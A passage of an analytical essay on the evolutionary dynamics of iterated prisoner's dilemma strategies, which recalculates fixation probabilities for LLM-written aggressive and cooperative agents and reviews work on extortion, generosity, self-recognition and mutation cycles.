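| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

The predictions that follow are arithmetic from this table, not figures that Willis and colleagues report. Cooperative and neutral agents are similar enough to merge into one non-aggressive type, assuming that the two stay about equally common. An aggressive agent then earns 2.175 against a non-aggressive one, and two non-aggressive agents earn 2.9925 each. Each type does best against itself, so there is an invasion threshold for the non-aggressive type:

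$$x^*=\frac{1.81-1.55}{2.9925-1.55-2.175+1.81}=\frac{0.26}{1.0775}\approx 24\%.$$

Non-aggressive agents make up 33% of the 8:2:2 population and 67% of the 4:4:4 population. Both shares are above the threshold, so the replicator equation predicts that aggression disappears from either starting population.

For the Moran process, let i be the number of aggressive agents. Summed over 11 opponents, the payoffs per round are 1.81(i − 1) + 2.175(12 − i) for an aggressive agent and 1.55i + 2.9925(11 − i) for a non-aggressive one. The ratio of the second to the first is the g/f of the fixation formula:

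| Aggressive agents | Aggressive payoff | Non-aggressive payoff | Ratio | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.93 | 31.48 | 1.316 | 1.316 |
| 2 | 23.56 | 30.03 | 1.275 | 1.677 |
| 3 | 23.20 | 28.59 | 1.233 | 2.067 |
| 4 | 22.83 | 27.15 | 1.189 | 2.458 |
| 5 | 22.47 | 25.71 | 1.144 | 2.812 |
| 6 | 22.10 | 24.26 | 1.098 | 3.088 |
| 7 | 21.74 | 22.82 | 1.050 | 3.242 |
| 8 | 21.37 | 21.38 | 1.000 | 3.243 |
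| 9 | 21.01 | 19.94 | 0.949 | 3.078 |
| 10 | 20.64 | 18.49 | 0.896 | 2.757 |
| 11 | 20.28 | 17.05 | 0.841 | 2.319 |

The denominator, one plus the sum of all the running products, is 29.06. If the population starts with eight aggressive agents, the numerator is one plus the sum of the first seven products, or 17.66, so aggression takes over with probability 17.66/29.06, or 61%. If it starts with four, the probability is 6.06/29.06, or 21%. Willis and colleagues report 66% and 14%. The calculated values depend somewhat on the merging. With the cooperative strategies' payoffs alone, the threshold is 22% and the two probabilities are 58% and 18%.

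With eight aggressive agents, the two types earn almost exactly the same payoff. The 8:2:2 start is 33% non-aggressive, which is well above the infinite-population threshold of 24% but right at the break-even point for 12 agents. The break-even point is higher in the smaller population because a non-aggressive agent has only three non-aggressive partners, while an aggressive agent has four, and non-aggressive partners give the highest payoffs.

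Keeping the same proportions in larger populations gives:

| Agents | Non-aggressive share at which payoffs are equal | Aggression takes over from two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 33% | 61% |
| 120 | 25% | 26% |
| 1,200 | 24% | 1% |
| Infinite | 24% | 0% |

At 120 agents, the missing partner hardly matters, but chance still does because the population starts only about ten agents from the break-even point. If the three attitudes start in equal shares instead, aggression's probability of prevailing is already below 0.1% at that size. The replicator equation's usefulness as a guide for these strategies therefore depends on the starting mix as well as on population size. It would be badly wrong for a market with a few dozen agents and an aggressive majority.

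### Neutral results, and how much 100 runs can show

From the 8:2:2 start, in which eight of the 12 agents were aggressive, the result for aggression was 66%. This is close to the neutral benchmark, which Traulsen and Hauert give as i/N for a strategy with i users out of N, or 67% here. Willis and colleagues therefore conclude that aggressive agents were neither advantaged nor disadvantaged.

They also expected aggression to have an advantage if the non-aggressive minority were smaller than a third. This is correct for payoffs, since aggressive agents earn more than the others when there are nine of them. It is less clear for takeovers. The formula gives aggression a 72% chance of taking over from nine agents, compared with a neutral 75%, and about 83% from ten, which is roughly neutral. Its chance is above neutral only from eleven, at 92.0% compared with 91.7%. This is because the payoff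 gap is larger on the other side of the break-even point, where there are fewer aggressive agents. A lone non-aggressive agent earns 16% less than the aggressive ones, while a lone aggressive agent earns 24% less than the others. A run that drifts towards fewer aggressive agents therefore meets stronger selection against aggression than the selection for aggression in a run that drifts the other way.

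One hundred runs are too few to settle this. The standard error of a proportion p is the square root of p(1 − p)/100, which is nearly 5 percentage points here. A result of 66% is therefore compatible with true values from about 57% to 75%. That range includes the calculated 61%, the neutral 67% and a modest advantage for aggression. It would take roughly 500 runs to have an 80% chance of telling 61% from 67%. (The published percentages for this condition also add up to 102%, so at least one of them is slightly off.)

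The 4:4:4 result is much clearer. A 14% takeover rate is about four standard errors below the neutral 33%, so aggression was at a disadvantage. The rate is 1.7 standard errors below the calculated 21%, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, a short version of the study, suggest that an aggressive population might sustain itself, because GPT-4o's default aggressive strategies are the best reply to each other. This protection looks weak in a population of 12. By the same formula, a lone non-aggressive agent would take over an all-aggressive population 8.0% of the time, just below the 8.3% expected if neither strategy had an advantage. A lone aggressive agent would take over a non-aggressive population 3.4% of the time.

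### Why noise can help a strategy that still earns less

Willis and colleagues found that action noise raised the share of aggressive endings in eleven of the twelve comparisons across the two models, even though, with noise, the aggressive attitude earned less than the other two against every kind of opponent. Their explanation is that noise can hide aggression. Without noise, an opponent that breaks a run of cooperation must be trying to exploit you, but with noise it may have done so by accident, so there is less reason to retaliate.

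Applying the same arithmetic to GPT-4o's other payoff tables suggests how both findings can be true:

| GPT-4o prompt | Noise | From 4:4:4: calculated | From 4:4:4: simulated | From 8:2:2: calculated | From 8:2:2: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No | 21% | 14% | 61% | 66% |
| Refine | No | 19% | 19% | 49% | 49% |
| Prose | No | 12% | 13% | 40% | 35% |
| Default | Yes | 20% | 16% | 52% | 59% |
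| Refine | Yes | 26% | 28% | 59% | 63% |
| Prose | Yes | 26% | 23% | 59% | 60% |

All twelve simulated values are within two standard errors of the calculated ones. This is good agreement, given that the formula uses only two strategies and average payoffs, while the simulations had three attitudes and drew a new strategy for every match.

With the prose prompt and no noise, non-aggressive agents earn 21% to 23% more than aggressive ones, whatever the mix of the two in the population. With noise, they earn only 5% to 6% more. Selection against aggression is then so weak that random drift decides most runs, and aggression's chance of taking over rises towards its starting share. In the replicator equation, which has no drift, the same change would only slow aggression's decline. The gap probably shrinks both because noise hides some exploitation and because accidental retaliation between friendly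 agents lowers their payoffs.

Noise reduced the payoffs between cooperative strategies most for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the default prompt, its cooperative strategies earned 2.99 per round with each other without noise and 2.07 with it, less than the 2.25 that two error-prone tit-for-tat agents average. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies still earned 2.62 with noise. The prose prompt raised Claude's payoff with noise to 2.51, perhaps because a real-world scenario makes it more natural to allow for accidents.

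Noise lowered the share of aggressive endings in only one comparison, GPT-4o with its default prompt, where the share fell from 66% to 59%. The formula also gives a fall, from 61% to 52%. Here noise removed the advantage that aggressive agents had against each other. They earned 1.52, while a non-aggressive agent facing them earned about 1.69. With 100 runs per condition, though, the observed 7-point drop is only about one standard error.

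### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) extended the experiment in May 2026 to GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of the 48 conditions had 500 runs, which lowered the standard error to about 2 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents, in the order default, prose, refine. The last two rows are the original results.

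| Model | 4:4:4 | 4:4:4 with noise | 8:2:2 | 8:2:2 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2, 5, 23 | 24, 28, 29 | 12, 32, 59 | 60, 64, 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2, 24, 21 | 20, 40, 36 | 24, 65, 56 | 61, 77, 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14, 19, 27 | 31, 36, 32 | 36, 60, 62 | 63, 70, 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2, 12, 4 | 14, 31, 25 | 22, 46, 28 | 52, 66, 60 |
| GPT-4o | 14, 13, 19 | 16, 23, 28 | 66, 35, 49 | 59, 60, 63 |
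| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4, 14, 16 | 15, 17, 37 | 36, 41, 50 | 41, 61, 60 |

Without noise, aggression finished below its starting share in every condition for the four newer models. Noise increased aggressive endings in all 24 comparisons. Averaged over the four models and three prompts, they rose from 13% to 29% with the balanced start and from 42% to 65% with the aggressive start. The averages with noise are close to the neutral values of 33% and 67%, as expected if noise mainly weakens selection.

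Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't fit that account. With noise, its prose strategies ended in aggression 40% of the time from 4:4:4 and 77% from 8:2:2, respectively about three and five standard errors above the neutral rates. Aggression seems to have had a real advantage in these conditions. Zúñiga Bolívar counts two noisy 8:2:2 conditions above 67%, but the published table has three (77%, 73% and 70%), and the 70% result is within sampling error of neutral.

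A model whose aggressive strategies rarely take over the population does not necessarily write mild strategies. The takeover rate measures how well strategies labelled aggressive compete, and those that defect relentlessly compete badly. GPT-5.4 Mini's default aggressive strategies cooperated in less than 3% of rounds against strategies of any attitude. This provoked retaliation and left them with barely more than 1 point per round, and they took over in only 2% of runs from the balanced start. Gemini 3.1 Pro's default aggressive strategies cooperated 41% of the time even with each other, and took over in 14% of runs.

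Zúñiga Bolívar mainly concludes that a cooperative bias persists in the newer models, since the cooperative attitude was the most common ending in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt, without noise and from the balanced start. This count is less informative than it looks because cooperative and neutral agents behave so similarly that a handful of runs can determine which ending is more common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the default prompt, for example, counts as an exception because neutral won by 4 runs out of 500. The low rate of aggressive endings is stronger evidence of the bias, but it may be specific to this set-up, since Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent tension with later work by the original group, in which newer models did worse in games among hundreds of agents.

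### Self-refinement

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies made the aggressive ones more competitive in all four newer models. Zúñiga Bolívar measures this by dividing the average payoff of aggressive strategies by that of cooperative ones, giving equal weight to the three kinds of opponent. A ratio of 1 means both types of strategy do equally well.

| Default → refine, no noise | Aggressive payoff ÷ cooperative payoff | Payoff between two aggressive agents | Aggressive endings from 8:2:2 |
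|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 2.43 | 12% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.51 → 0.82 | 1.23 → 1.49 | 24% → 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 → 0.93 | 1.99 → 2.16 | 36% → 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.45 → 0.58 | 1.02 → 1.07 | 22% → 28% |

Willis and colleagues had seen the payoff gap narrow in GPT-4o and called this potentially dangerous, because competitive aggressive strategies are more likely to survive. The cause they found makes the result less alarming, since the refined aggressive strategies cooperate more, so both players earn more.

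For Claude Sonnet 4.6, refinement made aggressive endings about five times as common from the 8:2:2 start, but it also raised an all-aggressive population's payoff from 1.00 to 2.43 per round. If every other ending is worth about 3, the average payoff at the end of a run falls only from 2.76 to 2.66. The concern is more justified for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because aggressive endings more than doubled and a population of its refined aggressive agents still earned only 1.49.

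### Whether the differences belong to the models

Zúñiga Bolívar reports that the provider was the strongest correlate of how runs ended, but warns against treating it as the cause. Each provider's own model turned its strategies into code, so a difference could come from how the model approaches the game, from the provider's training choices or from how faithfully the model codes a strategy. The extension introduced this problem, since GPT-4o wrote all the code in the original study. The two Google models also differ considerably from each other, which is hard to explain by provider.

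Another limitation is that every run for a given model and prompt draws on the same 75 strategies. The significance tests treat the 500 runs as independent, so they can show that two sets of strategies differ, but a model might write a rather different set if asked again. Running more simulations wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that the conclusions apply only to the sets tested. The first version of the paper accidentally used incomplete sets for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 21 strategies for the prose prompt and 7 for refine. Replacing them changed the most common ending for the refine prompt from neutral to cooperative.

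*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026), a follow-up, addressed the coding problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for four Chinese models. From the balanced start without noise, their default strategies ended in aggression in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max, 2% for Kimi K2.5, 8% for GLM-5.1 and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Sizeable differences between models therefore remain when one model writes all the code. From 8:2:2, the share of runs ending in aggression ranged from 17% to 70% across models and prompts.

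To check whether the choice of coding model mattered, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 recode 8 of the 75 strategies in each set. The share of aggressive endings changed by at most 4 percentage points, which the paper treats as evidence that the result is robust. But about nine tenths of the code was unchanged, so a large change was unlikely, and the 4-point change was a rise from 9% to 13% for DeepSeek's default strategies. Even this small recoding changed the most common ending in five of twelve cases, always between cooperative and neutral. Recoding every strategy would be a much better test.

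The strategies in all these experiments also stay fixed while the population evolves. Selection can make an attitude more common, but no model uses the results to improve its strategy. In *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, models revise their code after analysing tournament results. The revisions produced cooperative strategies that outperformed standard reciprocal ones, and deceptive strategies that win an opponent's cooperation and then exploit it.

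## Extortionate, generous and machine-trained strategies at different population sizes

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found simple rules for exploiting a partner. The rules guarantee a player several times its partner's gain from cooperation, whatever the partner does. A player using such a rule never loses a long match, but the rule spreads only in very small populations.

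### Controlling the payoffs with four probabilities

A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, based only on the previous round, with one for each possible outcome of that round. Listing the player's own action first, the order is CC, CD, DC, DD, so tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), win-stay lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1) and always-defect is (0, 0, 0, 0). Press and Dyson, who study infinitely long games, prove that a longer memory gives an opponent no advantage against a memory-one player, because some memory-one opponent would produce the same average scores.

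Call the players X and Y, and let $v_{CC}$, $v_{CD}$, $v_{DC}$ and $v_{DD}$ be the shares of rounds with each outcome. After CD, X has just cooperated and will cooperate again with probability $p_{CD}$, so its chance of cooperating changes by $p_{CD}-1$. After DC, it changes by $p_{DC}$. X's cooperation rate can't rise or fall forever, so over a long game these changes average zero:

$$v_{CC}(p_{CC}-1)+v_{CD}(p_{CD}-1)+v_{DC}\,p_{DC}+v_{DD}\,p_{DD}=0.$$

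Now suppose X picks its probabilities so that each of the four changes equals α times X's payoff in that outcome, plus β times Y's payoff, plus a constant γ. The equation then becomes

$$\alpha s_X+\beta s_Y+\gamma=0,$$

where $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the average payoffs per round. Y's strategy affects how often each outcome occurs, but it can't break this relation. Press and Dyson derived the result by making a determinant equal zero, so they called these strategies zero-determinant. The shorter proof used here comes from Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*.

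The only restriction is that all four probabilities must be between 0 and 1. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, X can hold Y's average payoff at any value from 1 to 3, but X can't fix its own.

X can also demand a larger share of whatever the two players earn above 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Press and Dyson give an example in which X's surplus is three times Y's. In each outcome, one computes X's surplus minus three times Y's and divides by 26:

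| Last round (X, Y) | Payoffs (X, Y) | X's surplus − 3 × Y's surplus | Probability that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| C, D | 0, 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| D, C | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| D, D | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any divisor of 13 or more would enforce the same relation, $s_X-1=3(s_Y-1)$. With the same four probabilities, X averages 3.73 and Y averages 1.91 when Y always cooperates, and they average 2.36 and 1.45 when Y plays win-stay, lose-shift. Both average 1 if Y always defects. They also average 1 if Y plays tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat forces equal payoffs, and the relation allows equal payoffs only at 1.

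If the extortioner X never changes its strategy, its partner Y earns most by always cooperating. Press and Dyson simulated a Y that adjusted its strategy in small steps to raise its own payoff, against an X that demanded five times Y's surplus. In all ten runs they plot, Y ended up cooperating fully and earned 1.59 per round, while X earned 3.94. If Y understands that it is being extorted, it could refuse to cooperate in the hope that X will demand less. Refusing would lower both payoffs, and it works only if X is still monitoring Y's play.

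### Winning matches without spreading

This result led to claims that selfishness had beaten tit-for-tat. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, objected that tit-for-tat never wins a match and succeeds by having many high-scoring matches. He cited a tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin in which an extortioner with factor 2 won the second-highest number of matches but came second to last in total points. Always-defect won the most matches and scored the fewest points.

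Copying makes low scores between extortioners especially harmful to them, because others copy an extortioner that does well and extortioners then meet each other more often. Each demands a surplus over 1 that is three times the other's. Both can get this only if both surpluses are zero, so they earn 1 each.

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, tested a related strategy, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds any partner to exactly 2 points. It beats win-stay, lose-shift in direct play by 2.45 to 2. But two players using it earn only 2 each, while two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each. Under the replicator equation, win-stay, lose-shift therefore takes over from any starting mix. Simulations of 1,024 agents, averaged over 40 runs, showed qualitatively the same dynamics. Chance makes little difference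 here because the population is large and there is no invasion threshold.

They then let the strategies mutate, starting with everyone using this zero-determinant strategy. Over about 500 generations, the population evolved towards a forgiving, mostly cooperative strategy, even though the zero-determinant strategy has a slight advantage over that cooperator when nothing mutates. It earns 2.125 against the cooperator, while the cooperator earns 2.11 against itself. Mutated copies of a zero-determinant strategy usually lose the exact relation between payoffs, and Adami and Hintze argue that this makes the strategy unstable.

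### Why extortion can pay in a very small population

Agents don't play against themselves, so in a small population an agent can outscore the others by lowering their average payoffs more than its own. Biologists call this spite. A lone extortioner with factor 3 among win-stay, lose-shift players earns 0.64 points less per round than it would under mutual cooperation, while its partner earns 1.55 less. Each partner meets the extortioner in only one of its N − 1 matches, so its average falls by 1.55/(N − 1). That is 0.77 with three players, which is more than the extortioner loses, and 0.52 with four, which is less.

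The same thing happens when extortioners are common. Suppose a lone outsider earns a surplus u against each extortioner. Each extortioner gets 3u from the outsider and nothing from the other extortioners, so it averages 3u/(N − 1), and the outsider earns more when N > 4. For a general extortion factor χ, the condition is N > χ + 1. Hilbe and colleagues show that win-stay, lose-shift earns more than an extortioner above this size, whatever the mix of the two.

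Putting the long-run payoffs into the Moran formula, with fitness equal to payoff, gives these chances of takeover:

| Players | Lone extortioner replaces win-stay, lose-shift | Lone win-stay, lose-shift player replaces extortioners | Neutral benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.9% | 38.1% | 50% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 29.6% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 23.7% | 25.7% | 25% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 21.8% | 10% |

The replicator equation predicts that win-stay, lose-shift wins in every row. The predicted direction of selection is wrong for two or three players but already correct for four.

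Hilbe and colleagues also simulated evolution in the donation game with mutants drawn from all memory-one strategies. For the benefits and costs they chose, extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten. In larger populations, strategies resembling win-stay, lose-shift took over and average payoffs rose.

Extortioners could still help cooperation get started. They earn the same as always-defect when the two meet, so they can replace defectors through drift. Once defectors are rare, win-stay, lose-shift can replace the extortioners. In simulations with only always-defect and win-stay, lose-shift, the population could remain stuck in defection for a long time. Adding extortioners helped it escape, as did adding tit-for-tat.

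Extortion is more likely to succeed when the two players in each match come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues found that neither population could extort the other when both evolved at the same speed, but when one adapted much faster, the slower one ended up with more than 90% of the surplus in their example. The fast side learned to cooperate with the extortioners before the slow side could switch to plain defection. For buying and selling agents, this suggests that the side whose owners update less often might have an advantage, at least if the other side pursues only its own payoff.

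### Generosity and its limits

The algebra behind extortion also allows a player to accept more than its share of the losses. A generous strategy with factor g enforces

$$3-s_X=g\,(3-s_Y),\qquad g>1,$$

so X falls short of the cooperative payoff by g times as much as Y does. For g = 2, Shulman gives the probabilities (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). X always cooperates after mutual cooperation and after exploiting Y, and sometimes forgives a defection. It gets 0.78 against always-defect, which gets 1.89, and 1.40 against the factor-3 extortioner, which gets 2.20. It never outscores a partner in the long run. But two such players earn 3 each, so in a large population an extortioner among them does worse than they do, and a lone generous player among extortioners does better than the extortioners.

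Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked how generous a strategy can be without letting others in. They call a resident strategy robust if no newcomer's fixation probability exceeds 1/N. Call the newcomer A and the resident B. The most dangerous newcomer cooperates perfectly with its own kind, so let both $W_{AA}$ and $W_{BB}$ equal R. The weak-selection condition for a population of size N then says that the resident is safe if

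$$(N+1)(R-W_{BA})\le(2N-1)(R-W_{AB}).$$

A generous resident loses g times as much as the newcomer, so it is robust only if

$$g\le\frac{2N-1}{N+1}.$$

The limit is 1 for two players, which allows no generosity. It rises to 1.25 for three players, 1.73 for ten and 1.97 for a hundred, and approaches 2 as N grows. The value 2 has the same origin as the one-third rule, in which payoffs against residents count double.

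Stewart and Plotkin also prove that when N is above 2, selection favours replacing any zero-determinant strategy that doesn't fully cooperate with itself with some generous strategy. In simulations of 100 players restricted to zero-determinant strategies, populations moved from extortion to generosity. When every memory-one strategy was allowed, extortioners were common and generous strategies nearly absent in very small populations. Larger populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict, though not necessarily most of their time, because these strategies occupy a tiny part of the strategy space.

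Win-stay, lose-shift is not robust by this test, and Stewart and Plotkin found a specific strategy that selection favours to replace it. Win-stay, lose-shift still did very well in their simulations. The most successful strategy depended on the population size, the mutation rate and the available competitors, so robustness under weak selection only partly predicts which strategies will be common.

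### Trained programs in populations of two to fourteen

Memory-one strategies keep the mathematics manageable, but software can remember an entire match. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) tested all 13,366 pairs of 164 strategies from an open-source library in Moran processes with 2 to 14 players. Each match lasted 200 rounds. For each pair and population size, they ran the process 1,000 times from each of several starting mixes, including a single player of each strategy in a population of the other.

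The library included strategies trained to earn high average payoffs in tournaments. An evolutionary algorithm had produced them by repeatedly altering the best performers and keeping the improvements. For this study, the researchers also trained three strategies, TF1, TF2 and TF3, each to take over a population in which it started as half the players. Each of the three is a finite state machine, a table in which the current state and the opponent's last action determine the next action and the next state.

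The table shows where some of the 164 strategies ranked, averaged over all opponents. Invasion means a strategy starts with one player, and resistance means it holds out against one newcomer.

| Strategy | Invasion, N = 2 | Invasion, N = 3 | Invasion, N = 14 | Resistance, N = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 2 | 43 | 101 | 102 |
| Extortioner, factor 4 | 16 | 81 | 145 | 117 |
| Generous, factor 2 | 112 | 92 | 70 | 68 |
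| Collective Strategy | 1 | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| TF1 | 7 | 13 | 46 | 2 |
| TF2 | 9 | 19 | 30 | 3 |
| TF3 | 14 | 4 | 16 | 13 |

Always-defect and extortion drop sharply in the rankings once there is a third player. The generous strategy rises but never gets near the top. This doesn't contradict Stewart and Plotkin's theorem, which does not apply to this strategy because its factor is above 1.8, the largest that is robust with 14 players. Even a robust strategy only has to do at least as well as the neutral benchmark, and many others can beat that. Knight and colleagues also point out that their matches are finite, while the theory uses long-run payoffs.

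The best invader from N = 6 upwards was a 16-state machine trained for tournament payoffs. With 14 players, its average probability of taking over was 21%, compared with 7.1% for a neutral invader. Its median was 7.9%, so it was close to neutral against a typical opponent. This is probably because two strategies that never defect first earn the same payoff. The high average came from a minority of opponents that it replaced much more easily. Most of the other top invaders also cooperated until the opponent defected and then retaliated.

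### Recognising one's own kind

The three strategies that best resisted invasion in the larger populations recognised their own kind from the first few moves. The human-designed Collective Strategy cooperates once and then defects. If the opponent makes the same two moves, it cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects permanently. It defects against all other opponents. TF1 works in much the same way but opens with two cooperations and a defection. TF2 opens with one cooperation and two defections when it meets itself.

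TF1 and TF2 developed these signals during training rather than being programmed with them. This probably happened because each candidate started with half the population and so had many copies of itself to cooperate with. The strategies trained for tournament payoffs didn't develop such signals. TF3 also started training with half the population but developed no signal, so this kind of training doesn't always produce one.

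With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two TF1 players each lose only 2 of a possible 600 points in a 200-round match by signalling to each other, and the signal lets them exclude nearly everyone else from cooperation. With 14 players, a lone newcomer replaced Collective Strategy 0.16% of the time on average, TF1 0.27% and TF2 0.51%, compared with 4.1% for TF3. A lone TF1 player, however, has no one to recognise, so it defects against almost everyone and provokes retaliation. This makes it a weaker invader than strategies that cooperate with strangers.

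This also explains how longer memory can help despite Press and Dyson's proof, which covers only one player's score against a given memory-one opponent. In a population, a strategy's score against copies of itself also matters, and a strategy that remembers the opening moves can treat those copies differently from other opponents.

Other strategies can imitate an opening. Adami and Hintze gave their zero-determinant players a visible tag and let them cooperate with anyone who carried it. These players had been losing to always-defect, but with the tag they won whenever they started as more than 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expected the advantage to be short-lived, since opponents would evolve to counter it. A strategy is harder to replace if it keeps checking its opponent's moves after the opening. Handshake uses the same opening as Collective Strategy but keeps cooperating even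 if the opponent then defects. In a population of 14, a single newcomer replaced Handshake 49% of the time in its worst pairing, while the worst figure for Collective Strategy was 8%, about the neutral rate. Agents that can read each other's code could do without a signal.

Knight and colleagues didn't test noise in these populations, but they expect it to make the signals unreliable. One wrong move in the opening could make two copies of a strategy treat each other as different strategies for the rest of the match. The rankings also depend on which strategies are in the library. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all the environments.

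Some strategies may avoid the trade-off between small and large populations. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes CAPRI, a deterministic strategy that bases each move on the previous three rounds. It cooperates with itself and doesn't let an opponent outscore it in the long run. The paper argues that CAPRI is robust at every population size and benefit-to-cost ratio. Only a tiny fraction of memory-three strategies have this property, so training might not find one easily.

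### People and language models facing such strategies

Extortion works best on a partner that adapts, so its success depends on how real partners respond. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with either an extortionate or a generous program. The extortioners outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous programs, because people held back cooperation even when this lowered their own earnings. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite ranking when matches were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Under those conditions, more than half of the extortioners averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. People may see less point in punishing a program because it can't be shamed into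 changing.

For language models, the evidence is less direct. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models chose each move after seeing the match so far, with 20 repetitions per pairing. They performed about as well as the best of 240 classical strategies, and sometimes better. The paper also reports that the models rarely provoked conflict, retaliated when provoked and noticed a change in the opponent's strategy within a few rounds. But a model could do well on average against 240 opponents and still give in to an extortioner.

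Short matches against predictable opponents can't show whether a language model would give in to extortion. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes games against fixed deterministic strategies, and its example prompt announces a ten-round match. An extortioner's moves are partly random, and it needs many rounds to enforce its share. A better test would run for hundreds of rounds against a fixed extortioner and measure whether the model gradually cooperates more, as Press and Dyson's simulated learner did, or refuses and accepts a lower payoff, as many people do.

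## Endless cycles of cooperation and defection, and how they are used to rank AI agents

In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) found that finite populations with occasional mutation can cycle among three strategies. Tit-for-tat can take over a population that always defects, unconditional cooperators can then replace tit-for-tat, and defectors can replace the cooperators. The cycles occurred even though always-defect was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that earns more against itself than any other strategy earns against it.

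Their model subtracts a small complexity cost from the payoff of tit-for-tat players for keeping track of what their partner did. When nobody defects, tit-for-tat therefore does slightly worse than always-cooperate, so selection as well as drift favours unconditional cooperation. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014) point out in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the cycle nevertheless spends nearly all its time close to tit-for-tat.

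### What the deterministic equations predict

Toupo and colleagues use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and games so long that the first round doesn't matter. With a cost c for tit-for-tat, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 − c | 3 − c | 3 − c |
| Always-cooperate | 0 | 3 | 3 |

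If the cost c is zero, the replicator equation takes almost every starting mix to some combination of tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. If c is positive, it leads to universal defection, because always-cooperate displaces tit-for-tat, and then always-defect displaces always-cooperate.

Adding mutation gives the replicator-mutator equation,

$$\dot{x}_i=\sum_j x_j\,\pi_j\,q_{ji}-x_i\,\bar{\pi},$$

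where $q_{ji}$ is the probability that a copy of a player using strategy j ends up using strategy i. Imhof and colleagues let each strategy turn into each of the others with the same probability. For some mutation rates and costs, even an infinite population then settles into a stable cycle. Toupo and colleagues allowed only one kind of mutation at a time, such as from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate, and found stable cycles for all six kinds, always in the same direction. The replicator equation without mutation cannot produce a stable cycle of this type with three strategies.

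When the only mutation is from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate, universal defection remains stable alongside the cycle, so an infinite population that starts with too many defectors never reaches the cycle. In a finite population, a lone tit-for-tat mutant can spread by chance, so the starting mix matters less in the long run than how much time the population spends with each strategy.

Deterministic cycles can also be irregular. In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) found that a mix of simple strategies based on the previous round can produce chaotic swings in cooperation.

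### A chain of takeovers

A simple method gives these shares of time if mutation is rare enough. Suppose each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The population is then almost always uniform, and one only has to track which strategy it is using. If a mutation occurs with probability μ per step and is equally likely to produce any of the other s − 1 strategies, a population using i switches to j with probability

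$$P_{ij}=\frac{\mu}{s-1}\,\rho_{ij},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the fixation probability of a single j player among i players. This is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its stationary distribution gives the share of time $w_i$ that the population spends with each strategy in the long run. To find it, one sets the flow out of each state equal to the flow in:

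$$w_i\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}=\sum_{j\neq i}w_j\,P_{ji}.$$

The mutation rate appears in every term and cancels. It determines how long a cycle takes but not the fraction of time the population spends playing each strategy.

Take 100 agents who copy each other by the Fermi rule with β = 1. They play ten-round matches, payoffs are averages per round, and tit-for-tat costs 0.01 per round. The fixation formula then gives:

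| Current strategy | Mutant | Chance that the mutant takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | 4.0% |
| Tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate | 1.6% |
| Always-cooperate | Always-defect | 87% |
| Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | 0.6% |

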